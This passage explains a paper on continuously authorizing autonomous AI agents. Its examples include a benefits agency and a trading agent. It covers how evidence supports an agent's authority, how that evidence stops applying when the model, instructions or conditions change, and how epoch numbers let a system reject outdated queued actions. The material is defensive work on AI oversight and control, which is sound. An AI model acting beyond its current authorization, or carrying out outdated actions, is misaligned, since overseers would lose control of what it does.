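3. The evidence that counts supports claims, such as "the agent drafts accurate letters."
4. A policy translates the supported claims into the authority that the agent has now, which can never exceed the ceiling.
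5. When that authority changes, the system increases a version number, called the epoch.

The second step contains the most useful idea. If *e* is an item of evidence and X(t) is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*, then *e* counts only if

Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, X(t))

A report on 300 clean cases can be validly signed and recent but no longer apply because the agent now runs on a different model. Operating conditions can also change while the agent stays the same. The paper gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. Those tests don't apply during a severe disruption, so the system might cut the agent's position limits or allow it only to make recommendations. The flood of unusual claims could likewise mean that the casework agent's earlier test results no longer apply.

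The benefits agency could write down what its own evidence depends on:

| Evidence | Stops applying when | Authority it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clean cases | The model or the instructions change | Drafting letters |
| Injection tests | The model changes, or 90 days pass | Reading documents from claimants |
| Test of reversing clerical corrections | The case management interface changes | Making those corrections |
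| Network test of the sandbox | The network rules or the container image change | Running payment programs |

The epoch deals with actions already under way. Suppose a caseworker approves a letter at 11:00, under epoch 41, and it waits in the print queue. At 14:00, staff find that the agent has been using outdated eligibility rules. The agent loses its authority to draft letters, and the epoch becomes 42. A print system that checks only for the caseworker's approval would still print the letter, but one that also compares epochs would reject it and send it back for a new decision. The harness's per-call check can't stop the letter, because the harness has no further role once it places the letter in the queue.

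The paper tested a working implementation in a single setting, a simulated trading system. In prepared scenarios, the software had to refuse anything the rules didn't allow, reduce authority when evidence lapsed, restore it when evidence returned, ignore irrelevant changes and reject outdated orders. A local gateway rejected those orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests show that the logic can run as intended, but not that it prevents harm, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

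*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes profiles that would adapt the system to safety, privacy or social requirements in other fields, but reports tests of only the trading profile. It also acknowledges that writing a requirement into a profile doesn't protect anyone if software can't reliably observe or enforce it. "Treat claimants with respect" would be such a requirement. Rejecting outdated actions also depends on the system that carries them out. If the benefits agency's print system can't compare epochs when it prints, an outdated letter can still go out.

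The harder problem for an agency is that people have to write the list of dependencies. If nobody records that the 300 cases depend on the instructions as well as the model, the agent will keep its authority after a prompt edit, and the dashboard will still show the evidence as valid even though it predates the edit. An assessor can look for such gaps by changing one thing at a time in a test copy and checking whether the agent loses the authority that depended on it.

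The design also restores the agent's authority when the supporting evidence is renewed. That is reasonable if the agent lost authority because a test expired and staff have since repeated it. After a suspension for a wrong payment or an unmatched call, the authorizing official should decide whether to restore authority, because new passing test results wouldn't explain what went wrong.
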